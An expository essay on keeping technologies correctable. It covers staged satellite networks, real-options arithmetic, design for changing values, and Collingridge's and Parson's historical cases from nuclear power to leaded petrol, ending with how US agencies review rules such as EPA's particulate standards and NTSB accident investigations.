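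In 2004, de Weck, de Neufville and Mathieu Chaize published a study of what would have happened if a company had instead launched a small satellite network and enlarged it only when enough customers appeared. They simulated 1,440 possible designs, then separated what a company can change after launch from what it can't. Operators can't easily alter a satellite's antenna or transmitter in orbit, but they can move the satellites and launch more of the same kind. This left 40 paths along which a network could grow. On one path, the company starts with 24 satellites at an altitude of 2,000 kilometres, then brings them down to 800 kilometres and adds 30 more.

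For demand, they borrowed a model that analysts use for share prices:

ΔD / D = μΔt + σε√Δt

The left side is the proportional change in demand over a period Δt. The trend μ was 8% a year, the volatility σ was 40% a year, and ε is a random number, usually close to zero. They then simplified this into five three-year periods. Demand rises or falls by a set factor in each period, which gives 32 possible histories. With these figures, demand roughly doubles or halves each period, and doubling is slightly more likely.

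The simulated company launched the next stage whenever demand exceeded capacity. On the best path, the system's average lifetime cost was $1.36 billion, compared with $2.01 billion for a fixed network built to the same target capacity. Most of the $650 million saving came from futures in which demand stayed low and the company never paid for the later stages.

That figure should be treated with caution. The simulation starts with 50,000 users, a number the planners of 1991 did not have, and de Weck conceded that it benefits from hindsight. In his 2003 thesis, *Enhancing the economics of satellite constellations via staged deployment and orbital reconfiguration*, Chaize also found savings of about 30%, but added that a company must compare them with the price of the option. Satellites that can change orbit need special design features, and moving them into different orbital planes has traditionally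 used a lot of fuel, as Straub, Hastings and colleagues note in *Deployment Strategies for Reconfigurable Satellite Constellations*. The $650 million is the saving before paying for the ability to expand, so it is the most a company should pay for that ability.

Customers may not wait for the later stages either. A student at the lecture objected that a company could drive users away by expanding only once its network is full. De Weck agreed that it could expand earlier, for example at 80% of capacity. Science Trends' *A New Cost-Effective Deployment Strategy For Satellite Constellations* points out that starting with a thin worldwide network works best if demand is spread evenly over the globe and early customers tolerate poor service, but the profitable customers are concentrated in places such as Europe and the United States.

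Flexibility can also waste money. De Weck gave the example of a power producer with a contract under which the government buys all its output at a fixed price for twenty years. The contract removes the uncertainty about demand, so the producer might as well build a plant of exactly the right size. Where demand is uncertain, *Strategic and flexible LNG production under uncertain future demand*, a study of liquefied natural gas, cites improvements of 10 to 30% for flexible designs over fixed ones.

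### How likely the change has to be

A smaller example shows what a buyer has to know. Suppose a town is installing gas heating in a school and thinks it may have to replace the gas one day. An ordinary system costs £100,000. One with larger radiators and space outside for a heat pump costs £115,000. Converting to a heat pump later would cost £80,000 with the ordinary system and £10,000 with the prepared one.

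The town pays £15,000 extra now to save £70,000 if it converts. On average, preparing saves money if the chance of converting is above 15/70, or about 21%.

This assumes that the town will want a heat pump. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance that the replacement will be a heat pump and that otherwise it will be hydrogen, for which the preparations are useless. If the town has to replace the gas, the expected saving is now only £35,000. The threshold doubles to 15/35, or about 43%. The average total costs, in thousands of pounds, are:

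| Chance that the town replaces gas | Ordinary system | Prepared, heat pump certain to be the replacement | Prepared, heat pump only 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 116 | 119.5 |
| 30% | 124 | 118 | 128.5 |
| 50% | 140 | 120 | 137.5 |

At 30%, the decision depends entirely on how confident the town is about the kind of change. In general, preparing pays if:

p × m > 15/70

where *p* is the chance that the town will need a change and *m* is the chance that it has prepared for the right one. If the town sees five equally likely replacements, *m* is only 20%, and preparing for any one of them does not pay even if the town is certain to abandon gas. Knowing that something will have to change is therefore not enough. The buyer also needs a fairly good idea of the direction.

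The date matters much less. The radiators will be there whether the town converts in six years or nine, so it only needs to know roughly whether to expect the change within a few years or a few generations. At a discount rate of 5%, a saving of £70,000 ten years from now is worth £43,000 today, which raises the first threshold from 21% to 35%.

The buyer also doesn't need to know the exact size of the change. The garage owner could add one level at a time and stop when drivers stopped coming. In one future that de Neufville and his co-authors present, the garage grows to nine levels without anyone having to predict that number. The engineer still needs a rough upper limit to decide how much weight the columns should be able to carry. But the owner mainly had to foresee that people might want more parking on the same site, since strong columns would be little use if people wanted a park there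 instead.

Some preparations help with several possible changes. Suppose the school could include a large empty plant room for £5,000, which would save £20,000 whatever replaced the gas. The plant room would save much less than the radiators if the town chose a heat pump, but it would be worth its cost if the chance of any replacement exceeded 25%. A buyer who is unsure which change will come may do better with modest, general flexibility than with thorough preparation for one change.

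The garage also follows Collingridge's advice to keep fixed costs low. Building four levels initially cost $8 million less than building six, and that saving gives the owner some protection if demand falls short for any reason. The extra spending on columns pays off only if demand grows.

### When people's values change

So far the uncertainty has been about facts, such as how many people will want to park. People can also change their minds about what matters. Van de Poel proposed ways to design for this in *Design for value change* (2018), and Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues developed them further in *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023).

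They describe several ways that values can change. A value such as sustainability may be new to a whole field. An old value may become relevant to a particular technology, as health did for wind turbines when studies found that their noise could harm people living nearby. Priorities can shift, as they did when car designers, who used to concentrate on protecting the people inside, gradually paid more attention to pedestrians and cyclists. Sometimes people reinterpret a value, as when they came to think of privacy more in terms of data than physical space. Or they may keep a value and set new requirements for it, as the European Union did when it banned battery cages for hens.

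Designers can respond by making a technology adaptable, like the care device whose automated features a caregiver can turn off, or flexible in use, like the wearable sensor that the granddaughter came to use to keep in touch. Van Der Weij and his co-authors also describe value-robust designs, which remain good enough when values change, without anyone altering them or using them differently.

In the school calculation, adaptability lowers the cost of a later change. Flexibility in use can reduce that cost almost to nothing, but only for changes that the existing device already allows. Value robustness lowers *p*, the chance that the design will need to change.

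Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest finding a value-robust design by listing several sets of values that people might come to hold and choosing the design that scores best on average across them. Suppose that one wind turbine scores 10 if people care mainly about electricity and 2 if they care mainly about quiet, while another scores 7 in both cases. Designers would choose the second, because its average is 7 and the first's is 6. But they have to think of quiet to include it in the comparison, and engineers who had never heard of turbine noise causing illness would probably have chosen the first turbine. Van Der Weij and colleagues accept that their strategy may require such anticipation.

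The strategies can also conflict. A designer may make a device technically robust, so that it keeps working in unexpected conditions such as a change in the weather, by removing ways to adjust it. The device is then harder to adapt if people's values change.

### What the calculations leave out

The garage and satellite studies both simulate an uncertainty that the engineers already knew about, the number of customers, so they could give it a starting value, a trend and a range. A simulation cannot vary a harm that nobody has included in the model, such as the harm from leaded petrol. The studies are good evidence that flexibility pays when people know what they are uncertain about, but much weaker evidence that it pays when they don't, which is the situation that worried Collingridge.

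These calculations also cover mainly the owner's money. The garage model includes parking fees, rent and construction, but not the exhaust and traffic the garage brings to the neighbourhood. A neighbour might well prefer the fixed garage, which can never grow beyond six levels. A planner could add such harms as a cost, but would have to estimate them first. Waiting to learn more can be very valuable when a harm is irreversible, but the garage model includes only the money that waiting saves the owner.

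Both options make it easier to expand. In the satellite model, capacity never goes down, because most of the costs are fixed and retiring satellites would leave gaps in coverage. Collingridge cared at least as much about being able to withdraw a technology, which an option to expand does little to help. Such an option may even speed up entrenchment by making growth cheap. The Tagus bridge fits Collingridge's concern better because its option allowed for a different kind of transport, so people crossing the river did not have to depend on cars.

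Finally, the simulated owners always use their options, because the engineers programmed them to. A real garage owner may need planning permission, a loan and patience for building work. According to De Weck's slides, a company can expand if demand is sufficient and its managers can afford it, and Iridium could not even keep up its bank loan payments. Managers also have to notice when it is time to act, so *Engineering Options Analysis (EOA)* (De Neufville, Smet and colleagues, 2019) calls for plans to monitor the project.

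In the school example, suppose the town is only 50% likely to have prepared for the right fuel, and there is also a 50% chance that whoever runs the school by then won't use the preparations. The threshold rises from 43% to 86%, and the town should probably buy the ordinary system. People do sometimes use an option many years after paying for it, as with the Tagus bridge, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

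## Historical cases: which technologies could be corrected

Collingridge studied historical cases to find out what happens when governments and companies regret a technology. Genus and Stirling list four of them: nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries, and the American space shuttle. He argued that their scale made mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

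### Four signs of an inflexible technology

Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

If a power station takes ten years to build, its owner may order several more before learning how well the first one performs. Large units also tend to be built in small numbers, so people get few chances to learn from them, and each mistake is big.

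A technology is capital-intensive if most of its cost comes before it produces anything. Suppose a plant costs £10 billion to build, lasts forty years and costs £100 million a year to run. Without interest, that averages £350 million a year. If a newer technology could supply the same electricity for £250 million a year in total, nobody would build the plant again. But an owner who already has one can't recover the £10 billion by closing it, so keeping it running saves £150 million a year compared with switching.

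Specialised infrastructure makes this worse, because people who abandon the technology also lose whatever they built to serve it. The four cases show these signs to different degrees:

| Technology | Lead time and size | Main early spending | Special infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Often ten years or so to the first electricity; one reactor can supply a large city | The reactor itself | Fuel plants, waste stores, high-voltage lines |
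| System-built high-rise housing | Each tower goes up quickly, but may house a hundred families | Panel factories and towers | Heavy cranes, lifts, factories for concrete panels |
| Large irrigation schemes | Years of work before the first harvest; one scheme may serve thousands of farms | Dams and main canals | Canals, drains, pumps |
| Space shuttle | Nine years from approval in 1972 to the first flight; a fleet of four | Designing and testing the vehicle | Launch pads, a long runway, satellites built to fit the cargo bay |

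High-rise housing fits least well. British councils liked system building because it was fast, but that speed let them put up many towers before they had learned much from the first ones. In May 1968 a gas explosion brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in east London, and killed four people. Tenants had begun moving in only about two months earlier. By then councils had built many other blocks from large concrete panels, and they had to check these and strengthen the weak ones.

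Irrigation can damage farmland slowly. Water seeping from canals and fields raises the water table, which can carry salt up to the roots of the crops. Engineers can fix this by draining the land, but they may have to lay drains across the whole irrigation scheme, and by then thousands of families may depend on the scheme.

The shuttle's problem was the lack of an alternative. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years. Many satellites had to wait for launch because the American government had been phasing out its conventional rockets, expecting the shuttle to replace them.

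Even software can be inflexible if the project is large enough. Collingridge and Margetts examined the computerisation of the British social security system and argued that large government computing projects can meet the same criteria for inflexibility. A benefits office can't easily change a system on which millions of payments depend, even if a programmer can change a line of its code in a minute.

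These cases show clearly why mistakes are expensive at large scale. They are much weaker evidence that large projects are usually mistakes, because Collingridge chose technologies that already had well-known problems. To show that, he would also have needed to study rigid projects that worked, such as London's Victorian sewers. The sewers had long lead times, huge units, high early costs and infrastructure useful for nothing else, but few Londoners regret them. Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In the inequality for choosing between flexible and rigid systems, these cases help to estimate *C*, the cost of a remedy, but are little help in estimating *p*, the chance of needing one.

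### How a forecast creates its own demand

In Collingridge's hedging circle, electricity planners forecast generous growth to be safe, and consumers then use the extra supply.

Each planner in the circle can be acting sensibly. Suppose demand in ten years is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 units, and being a unit short costs nine times as much as having a unit too many. Average costs are lowest at the capacity where:

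P(demand ≤ capacity) = cost of shortage / (cost of shortage + cost of surplus)

The right-hand side is 9/10, so the planner should build 116 units, although average demand is 100. The extra plants cost little to run once built, so the company has a reason to cut prices or promote electric heating. If customers use half the surplus, demand rises to 108. The forecast now looks much better than it was, and the next forecast starts from 108.

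Long lead times strengthen the circle. If the company could install small generators within a year or two, shortages would be brief and cost less. If a shortage cost only three times as much as a surplus, the best capacity would fall to 110.

The circle breaks if customers ignore the surplus, because the planners' mistake then becomes obvious. How strongly customers respond is an empirical question. *Envisioning surprises*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, predicts that a more plentiful and effortless supply will raise demand disproportionately in some sectors. For example, people may deal with heat waves by buying plug-in air conditioners instead of changing how they use their homes. This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of how customers responded in the systems Collingridge studied.

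*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar bias in fisheries, which the ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters identified. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and under political pressure, officials settle the doubt in favour of a larger catch. They exaggerate the stock to avoid a quarrel, much as power planners exaggerate demand to avoid a shortage, so uncertainty leads to expansion in both cases.

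### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of a lead compound to each gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns at the wrong moment. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923, although everyone involved knew that lead was a poison. Several workers died in 1924 after making the additive. Some American cities and states banned it, and the Surgeon General called a conference in 1925.

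Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the industry, told the conference that companies would stop selling leaded petrol if somebody showed that it endangered the public. A committee examined drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati did most of that research for decades.

Kehoe found lead even in people who had no contact with the additive, including villagers in rural Mexico. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body and that the body could safely get rid of small amounts. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so he was comparing one contaminated group with another. His work became the basis for the mistaken safety threshold that Collingridge complained about. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge expected such dogmatism to flourish where scrutiny is light or the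 people doing it can't judge the technology independently.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside the field who kept finding lead contamination in his samples while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that ordinary Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

By then carmakers had designed powerful engines around leaded fuel. In the United States, efforts to solve a different pollution problem reduced this dependence. From 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters to clean up other exhaust gases, and they needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins a converter. The government also limited the lead in ordinary petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars,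 stopped in 2021.

Leaded petrol is a difficult case for Collingridge's four signs. Refineries could buy the additive in small amounts and stop using it at any time, and they needed no ten-year building programme, so someone judging by scale would have called leaded petrol easy to correct. It lasted for decades because the people who profited from it also paid for most of the evidence about it, and because critics had to prove harm before anyone would act. After its use stopped, blood lead levels fell quickly, but people with brain damage from childhood lead exposure did not recover, and lead stayed in the soil beside busy roads.

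### Risks that governments did control

Parson's examples of successful control come mostly from the decades after Collingridge wrote. He points out that Collingridge based his argument mainly on experience from the 1960s and 1970s, especially with nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution, and on the history of the car.

Many of the successes involved new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. Regulators faced with a new engine already know how to measure its exhaust, and often have laws that apply to it. Parson concedes that they still act late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up, and people who want controls often fail in their first attempt or two. Later attempts get easier because opponents find it harder to argue that the pollution is too small to matter as the number of cars grows, or that controls are impossible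 or ruinous as engineers demonstrate cleaner designs.

So growth strengthens both the case for control and the industry that resists it, and Collingridge paid more attention to the resistance. But this kind of success depends on luck because, as Parson says, natural systems must not collapse or change irreversibly while regulators catch up.

Other successes came from building precaution into a system from the start. Nobody can predict every way an airliner or a reactor might fail, so engineers add backup systems and operators train for emergencies. A fairly small number of competent organisations run similar machines, so they can monitor them closely and share what they learn from accidents and near misses. People dread a disaster, so few politicians object to strict controls. Parson adds a third group, risks from scientific research itself, where funding bodies can restrict the work because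 they pay for it.

Parson's most surprising example is civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the worst case. Parson counts no radiation deaths from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979. For the public around Fukushima in Japan, where reactors failed in 2011, the projected number of radiation deaths also rounds to zero, though he attributes about fifty deaths to the evacuation. Japanese authorities have since linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and Parson cites a projection of 4,000 later deaths from cancer.

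He compares this with American coal power, whose pollution caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010. He suggests that the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors, suffered three such disasters a year and still saved thousands of lives. By his own figures, however, three disasters would cause about 12,100 deaths, so the switch would save only about 1,100 lives. He also notes an earlier projection of 10,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl, which would mean that even two disasters a year would kill more people than coal. The comparison still shows how much harm people can tolerate from a familiar technology, but it leaves out the land people had to abandon around Chernobyl.

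A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. A system that averages one catastrophe a century has about a 67% chance of getting through any given forty years without one. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge, but he thinks smaller failures provide useful evidence in the meantime.

A later case from aviation fits Parson's warning that knowledge is weakest just after a significant change. Boeing added new flight-control software to an old design, the 737, and two of the resulting 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash. They could do this partly because other aircraft could carry many of the passengers.

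Parson and Collingridge disagree about nuclear power largely because Parson asks how many people it has harmed, while Collingridge asks how easily a society could change its mind about it. A reactor can be both safe and inflexible. Its backup systems may even make it less flexible, since they add to the cost and the building time.

### What makes a risk hard to manage

Parson found that the most difficult environmental disputes began when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm. In the 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit showed how car exhaust forms smog in sunlight. In the 1960s Rachel Carson publicised how certain chemicals build up in animals' fat, and in the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the same chemicals disrupt hormones at much lower concentrations. Scientists need time to settle whether such a claim is true, and meanwhile the companies it threatens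 can present self-interested objections as scientific doubt. Governments may also need new laws and agencies. The dispute over leaded petrol was of this kind, because lead was already known to be poisonous and the new discovery was that small amounts of it also do harm.

Risks are also hard to manage when they depend mainly on how people respond to a technology. Drivers of efficient cars travel further because each mile costs less, which can undo up to a third of the fuel saving. The effects of smartphones on road safety and teenagers' social lives depend on how people use them. A government that wants to reduce these harms has to influence millions of people and may have to restrict freedoms they value.

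Some technologies are hard to regulate because they are hard to define exactly. Parson's examples include nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, names that each cover many different activities. A law that uses such a name to define what it covers may include harmless work and miss dangerous work. When legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, for example, the wording was so clumsy that scientists easily got around it with small advances.

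Parson sorted these cases after seeing how they turned out, and he doesn't present them as a complete or precise classification. His groups are best read as hypotheses about which risks will cause trouble next. They also suggest that Collingridge's signs of inflexibility miss some technologies that are hard to control. A smartphone is small, cheap and quick to replace, so it would count as flexible if judged by scale, but its social effects are among the hardest to control.

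### Nuclear power in three countries

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, compared the early decades of nuclear power in India, France and the United States and found three different outcomes. This suggests that physical scale alone does not determine how easily people can reverse a technology.

India's nuclear power programme was largely irreversible. The physicist Homi Bhabha's long-term, three-phase plan tied nuclear power to national pride and independence from foreign suppliers. The Department of Atomic Energy controlled both research and construction and reported directly to the prime minister. Secrecy kept outsiders from learning enough to challenge the programme, and almost nobody inside had a reason to challenge it.

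France kept nuclear power but changed the kind of reactor, which Bergen calls a partial reversal. Its atomic energy commission had developed gas-cooled reactors that were good at producing plutonium, and politicians treated their French design as a matter of national prestige. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, wanted the cheapest power and promoted the "competitive kilowatt-hour" as the standard instead. This helped EDF take over the building of power stations, and after 1968 France switched to reactors based on an American design.

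Nuclear power stopped expanding in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress gave these jobs to separate agencies in 1974. The new regulator imposed stricter safety rules, and environmental laws let opponents fight projects in court. Costs rose so much that private companies lost interest, and applications for new plants had stopped by the end of the decade. Bergen does not count this as a full reversal because existing reactors kept running and producing waste.

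Collingridge concludes that people can stop a technology more easily when its aims conflict, as cheap power and strict safety did in America, and when critics have enough information and authority to use that conflict. His emphasis on outsiders might miss cases like the French one, where the challenge came from a powerful organisation inside the programme.

Bergen admits that his focus on symbols and power may underrate economics. Costs clearly mattered in America, where high capital costs discouraged companies from starting new plants but gave owners a reason to keep the old ones. High capital costs can therefore help people stop a technology from spreading while making existing plants hard to give up.

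All three countries had built successful nuclear industries, so Bergen's comparison also leaves out countries that gave up nuclear power altogether. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. A country can therefore abandon even a large, capital-intensive technology, though Italy and Germany still have to deal with the waste.

### Making nuclear waste retrievable

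The Nuclear Energy Agency gives several reasons for keeping buried nuclear waste retrievable. Future generations might want the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel, or find a way to make the waste less dangerous. A repository might perform worse than expected. People might also accept a repository more readily if they know the decision isn't final.

Bergen repeats an objection by Yannick Barthe, a French sociologist. New treatments for the waste will probably take a long time to develop, and predictions about a repository become less certain the further ahead they go. The option to retrieve the waste therefore becomes more useful with time, but sealing the tunnels removes that option over the same period.

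Operators could keep the tunnels open, but only by giving up some safety. Burial is meant to protect people without anyone having to do anything, even if governments collapse or forget where the waste is. An open repository isolates the waste less completely, costs more, and needs somebody to guard and maintain it. If future engineers can easily recover the plutonium in spent fuel, somebody else may be able to recover it for a bomb.

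After its plan for a repository at Lyons, Kansas, failed in 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed storing nuclear waste on the surface, where operators could easily retrieve it. Opponents, including the Environmental Protection Agency, objected partly because they feared that a cheap temporary store would become permanent. The government dropped the proposal in 1975. US power companies still keep most of their spent fuel at reactor sites.

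Another option was reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel so that reactors can use them again, and leaves waste that stays dangerous for less time. In 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely because the plutonium could also be used in bombs. This may well have been the safer choice, but it left the country with longer-lived waste and made it more dependent on burial.

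Retrievability can even make burial as a whole harder to abandon. Bergen argues that when planners add it to answer their critics, they reduce the pressure to develop alternatives. He sees a similar risk in the treatments that might replace burial, because they need expensive plants that could become just as entrenched. He thinks full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable, because a technology needs some stability to work at all.

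France tried harder to keep its options open. After local protests against proposed burial sites for nuclear waste, a 1991 law required research on burial, long-term storage, and ways to separate and transform the most dangerous substances in the waste. In 2006 parliament chose burial, on condition that it stay reversible for at least a century. Britain's advisory Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) also still prefers burial to indefinite storage, and said in *Retrievability Considerations for Geological Disposal* (2018) that it knew of no analysis or experience that would change its view.

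## Surveys of periodic review: how often rules are learned from and changed

Britain's radioactive waste committee reviewed burial in 2018 and kept its earlier view. That result alone doesn't show whether the committee tested its view or merely repeated it. Governments have promised for decades to re-examine their old decisions. Such reviews seem an easy way to follow Collingridge's advice, since a rule is usually cheaper to change than a reactor. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out how often American agencies keep such promises.

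They were looking for what they called planned adaptation, which combines a commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch with an effort to gather new evidence.

### Thirty-two attempts to revisit old rules

A 1946 US law lets anyone ask a federal agency to amend a rule, and the agency must explain a refusal. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules. Only Bush's effort, a 90-day review of every federal rule in 1992, left a public record of what the agencies did. Murray Weidenbaum, who had advised Reagan and Bush, later wrote that it was "difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted".

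McCray and his co-authors started with that record, which two government lawyers had summarised in 1996. The summary covered nearly 40 agencies, but the team found only 11 initiatives worth examining. Administrative lawyers, agency staff and others suggested 12 more. The team also added nine government-wide schemes, such as the presidential orders, for a total of 32.

They then asked whether each initiative was authentic, meaning that it had been carried out and dealt with the substance of rules rather than paperwork. More than half failed this test. Six were announcements that an agency would review its rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had done so. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had planned to ask the public to nominate its three worst rules, but the researchers found no sign that it did. In 2002 the White House budget office reported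 that the public had named 71 rules in need of change. It thought 23 serious enough for the agency concerned to defend its rule in writing. By 2004 the office had apparently dropped the exercise.

The remaining initiatives also had to be relevant, which meant having both parts of planned adaptation. Five did:

| Programme | What prompts a re-examination | Who assembles the evidence |
|---|---|---|
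| Air quality standards | A five-year schedule | Government scientists, checked by outside advisers |
| Aircraft safety | Accidents and near misses | An independent investigation board |
| Safety of drugs already on sale | Reports of side effects | The drug regulator, largely from doctors' reports |
| Human nutrition guidelines | Once a roughly five-year routine, now whenever sponsors can pay | Panels of university scientists |
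| Animal nutrition guidelines | Whenever sponsors can pay | Expert panels at the National Academies |

### Changing without learning, and learning without changing

Some agencies changed their rules without finding out what effects the rules had had. The Department of Transportation shelved about 70 regulations. In *Lessons of the Past*, a talk on the same survey, Oye (2016) found no indication that the department had first gathered evidence of the regulations' effects.

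Others learned from their rules without changing them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a series of studies on how well its past road safety rules had worked. Its staff told McCray and colleagues that they did not know of any case in which the agency had used a study to adjust a rule.

An agency that studies its rules but doesn't change them pays for monitoring while any mistake continues to do harm. Changing rules without studying them also wastes money, because the agency pays for a remedy without knowing whether there was a mistake, and it may remove a rule that was working.

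Oye counted the cases somewhat differently in 2016, finding that three had changed without learning, seven had learned without changing, and four had done both. The results of the other 18 could not be traced. Oye's four include a review of radiation standards but leave out aircraft and drug safety. The classification therefore depends partly on judgement, but planned adaptation is rare in both counts.

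Neither count shows what share of American rules are kept up to date. The researchers found cases by asking around, not by drawing a random sample, so they may have missed an agency that revised its rules well but quietly. The 32 initiatives also range in size from a table of nutrients for farm animals to an order covering every federal regulation.

### How the air quality reviews work

McCray and colleagues considered the air quality programme the most fully developed of the five. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants, including lead, ozone and particulate matter (fine dust and soot). In 1977, Congress required EPA to review each limit every five years, in a provision added late to a larger bill.

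In a review, EPA scientists first summarise what researchers know about the pollutant's effects. An independent committee of experts then checks the summary and recommends whether to change the limit. EPA's policy staff weigh the options, and the head of the agency, the Administrator, decides. The Administrator must explain any important departure from the committee's advice and must not consider the cost of meeting the limit.

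EPA also commissioned new research on particulates. Congress gave the agency more money for this work than it had requested, and the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, helped plan a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. Oye emphasises the Harvard Six Cities research, which followed more than 8,000 people and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities, allowing for differences in age, smoking, work and other factors. A follow-up in the 1990s let the researchers study the effects of the policy itself.

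This evidence changed what EPA regulated as well as how strictly. The agency began with nearly all airborne particles, then concentrated on smaller ones as studies linked them more closely to illness:

| Year | EPA's decision on particulates | Years since the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | First limits, covering particles of almost any size | – |
| 1987 | Switched to particles under 10 micrometres | 16 |
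| 1997 | Added an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre for particles under 2.5 micrometres | 10 |
| 2006 | Kept the annual limit but tightened the daily one | 9 |
| 2013 | Lowered the annual limit to 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | Kept all the limits | 8 |
| 2024 | Lowered the annual limit to 9 | 3 |

By the end of 2020, the law had called for nine reviews of the particulate matter standards, and EPA had completed five. The first lasted from 1979 to 1987. These dates come from EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. McCray and colleagues note that EPA began several of its air quality reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to.

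EPA misses other deadlines too. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty*, it missed 84% of more than 1,000 deadlines under the Clean Air Act, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a free-market advocacy group that often criticizes EPA, and its figure covers many duties besides reviews. The delays may also show that five years is too short. McCray and colleagues thought a longer cycle might be adequate, and a U.S. House bill, the *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024*, proposed ten years. EPA's particulate reviews since 1987 have come about eight years apart, but the gaps might well grow if the deadline were ten years.

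Even a slow programme can be worth having. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that Clean Air Act rules produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and that particulate controls produced 90% of those benefits, which would be about two-thirds of the total. Such estimates are very uncertain.

### The particulate limit from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the expert committee could not agree whether an annual limit of 12 was strict enough. Some members thought the evidence of harm at low levels was too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found higher death rates even in places that met the limit. EPA agreed with the first group and kept the limit, and its critics sued.

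President Biden took office a month later, and EPA soon reopened the question. It added a supplement on newer studies to its 2019 assessment instead of writing a new assessment. This time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10. EPA chose 9 in March 2024.

New studies were only part of the reason the advice changed. EPA disbanded a panel of particulate specialists in 2018, under President Trump, and in 2021, under President Biden, it dismissed the whole committee and appointed a new one. Someone who knows only how the members voted can't tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much came from choosing different people to assess it.

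Industry groups and a coalition of states led by Kentucky challenged the new limit. After Trump returned to office, EPA stopped defending it. The agency first said it would write a replacement, then in November 2025 asked the court to strike the limit down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, points out that this would have let EPA skip the usual process of proposing a change and answering public comments.

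In June 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument by EPA and the industry groups that the agency could not revise a limit without a "thorough review" of the science. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) held that this requirement applies only to the five-yearly reviews. The law also allows EPA to act "earlier or more frequently", and the judges thought that demanding a full review each time would stop it from responding promptly to new science. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that the ruling may also help the present EPA reconsider limits it dislikes.

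The limit has had little practical effect so far. EPA had two years to name the areas that exceed it, after which their states must write plans to clean up the air. The agency missed that deadline, and a court in California has ordered it to name them by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). That will be more than five and a half years after EPA announced that 12 might be too high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), other business groups and 25 states have a petition pending that asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government has filed a brief on their side.

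Reviews of the other five pollutants are overdue. *NAAQS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, gives the last review of carbon monoxide as 2011 and of lead as 2016. In the past, environmental groups would have sued to force EPA to act, but now they are holding back because they expect to dislike what this EPA would decide. So a deadline that depends on lawsuits works only while someone able to sue expects to gain from the review.

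### Investigating accidents instead of waiting for a date

Aircraft safety reviews start with an event. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) quickly sends a team to find out why. The board then sends recommended changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, or to manufacturers and airlines. McCray and colleagues count this as planned adaptation because governments plan the capacity to investigate in advance, even though nobody schedules the reviews.

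Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners. Critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations for fixing the doors. Since 1975 the board has been separate from the Department of Transportation, and FAA staff who help with an investigation may not take part in deciding the probable cause. The board also studies near misses and looks for patterns across many accidents. By the time of the survey it had made well over 10,000 recommendations covering all forms of transport, and the organisations responsible had adopted more than 80% of them.

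This is an impressive share, but some recommendations matter more than others, and an investigator can raise the share by not asking for anything difficult. The board also can't order anyone to act. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, the FAA's analysts estimated that the aircraft might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed less than five months after the first.

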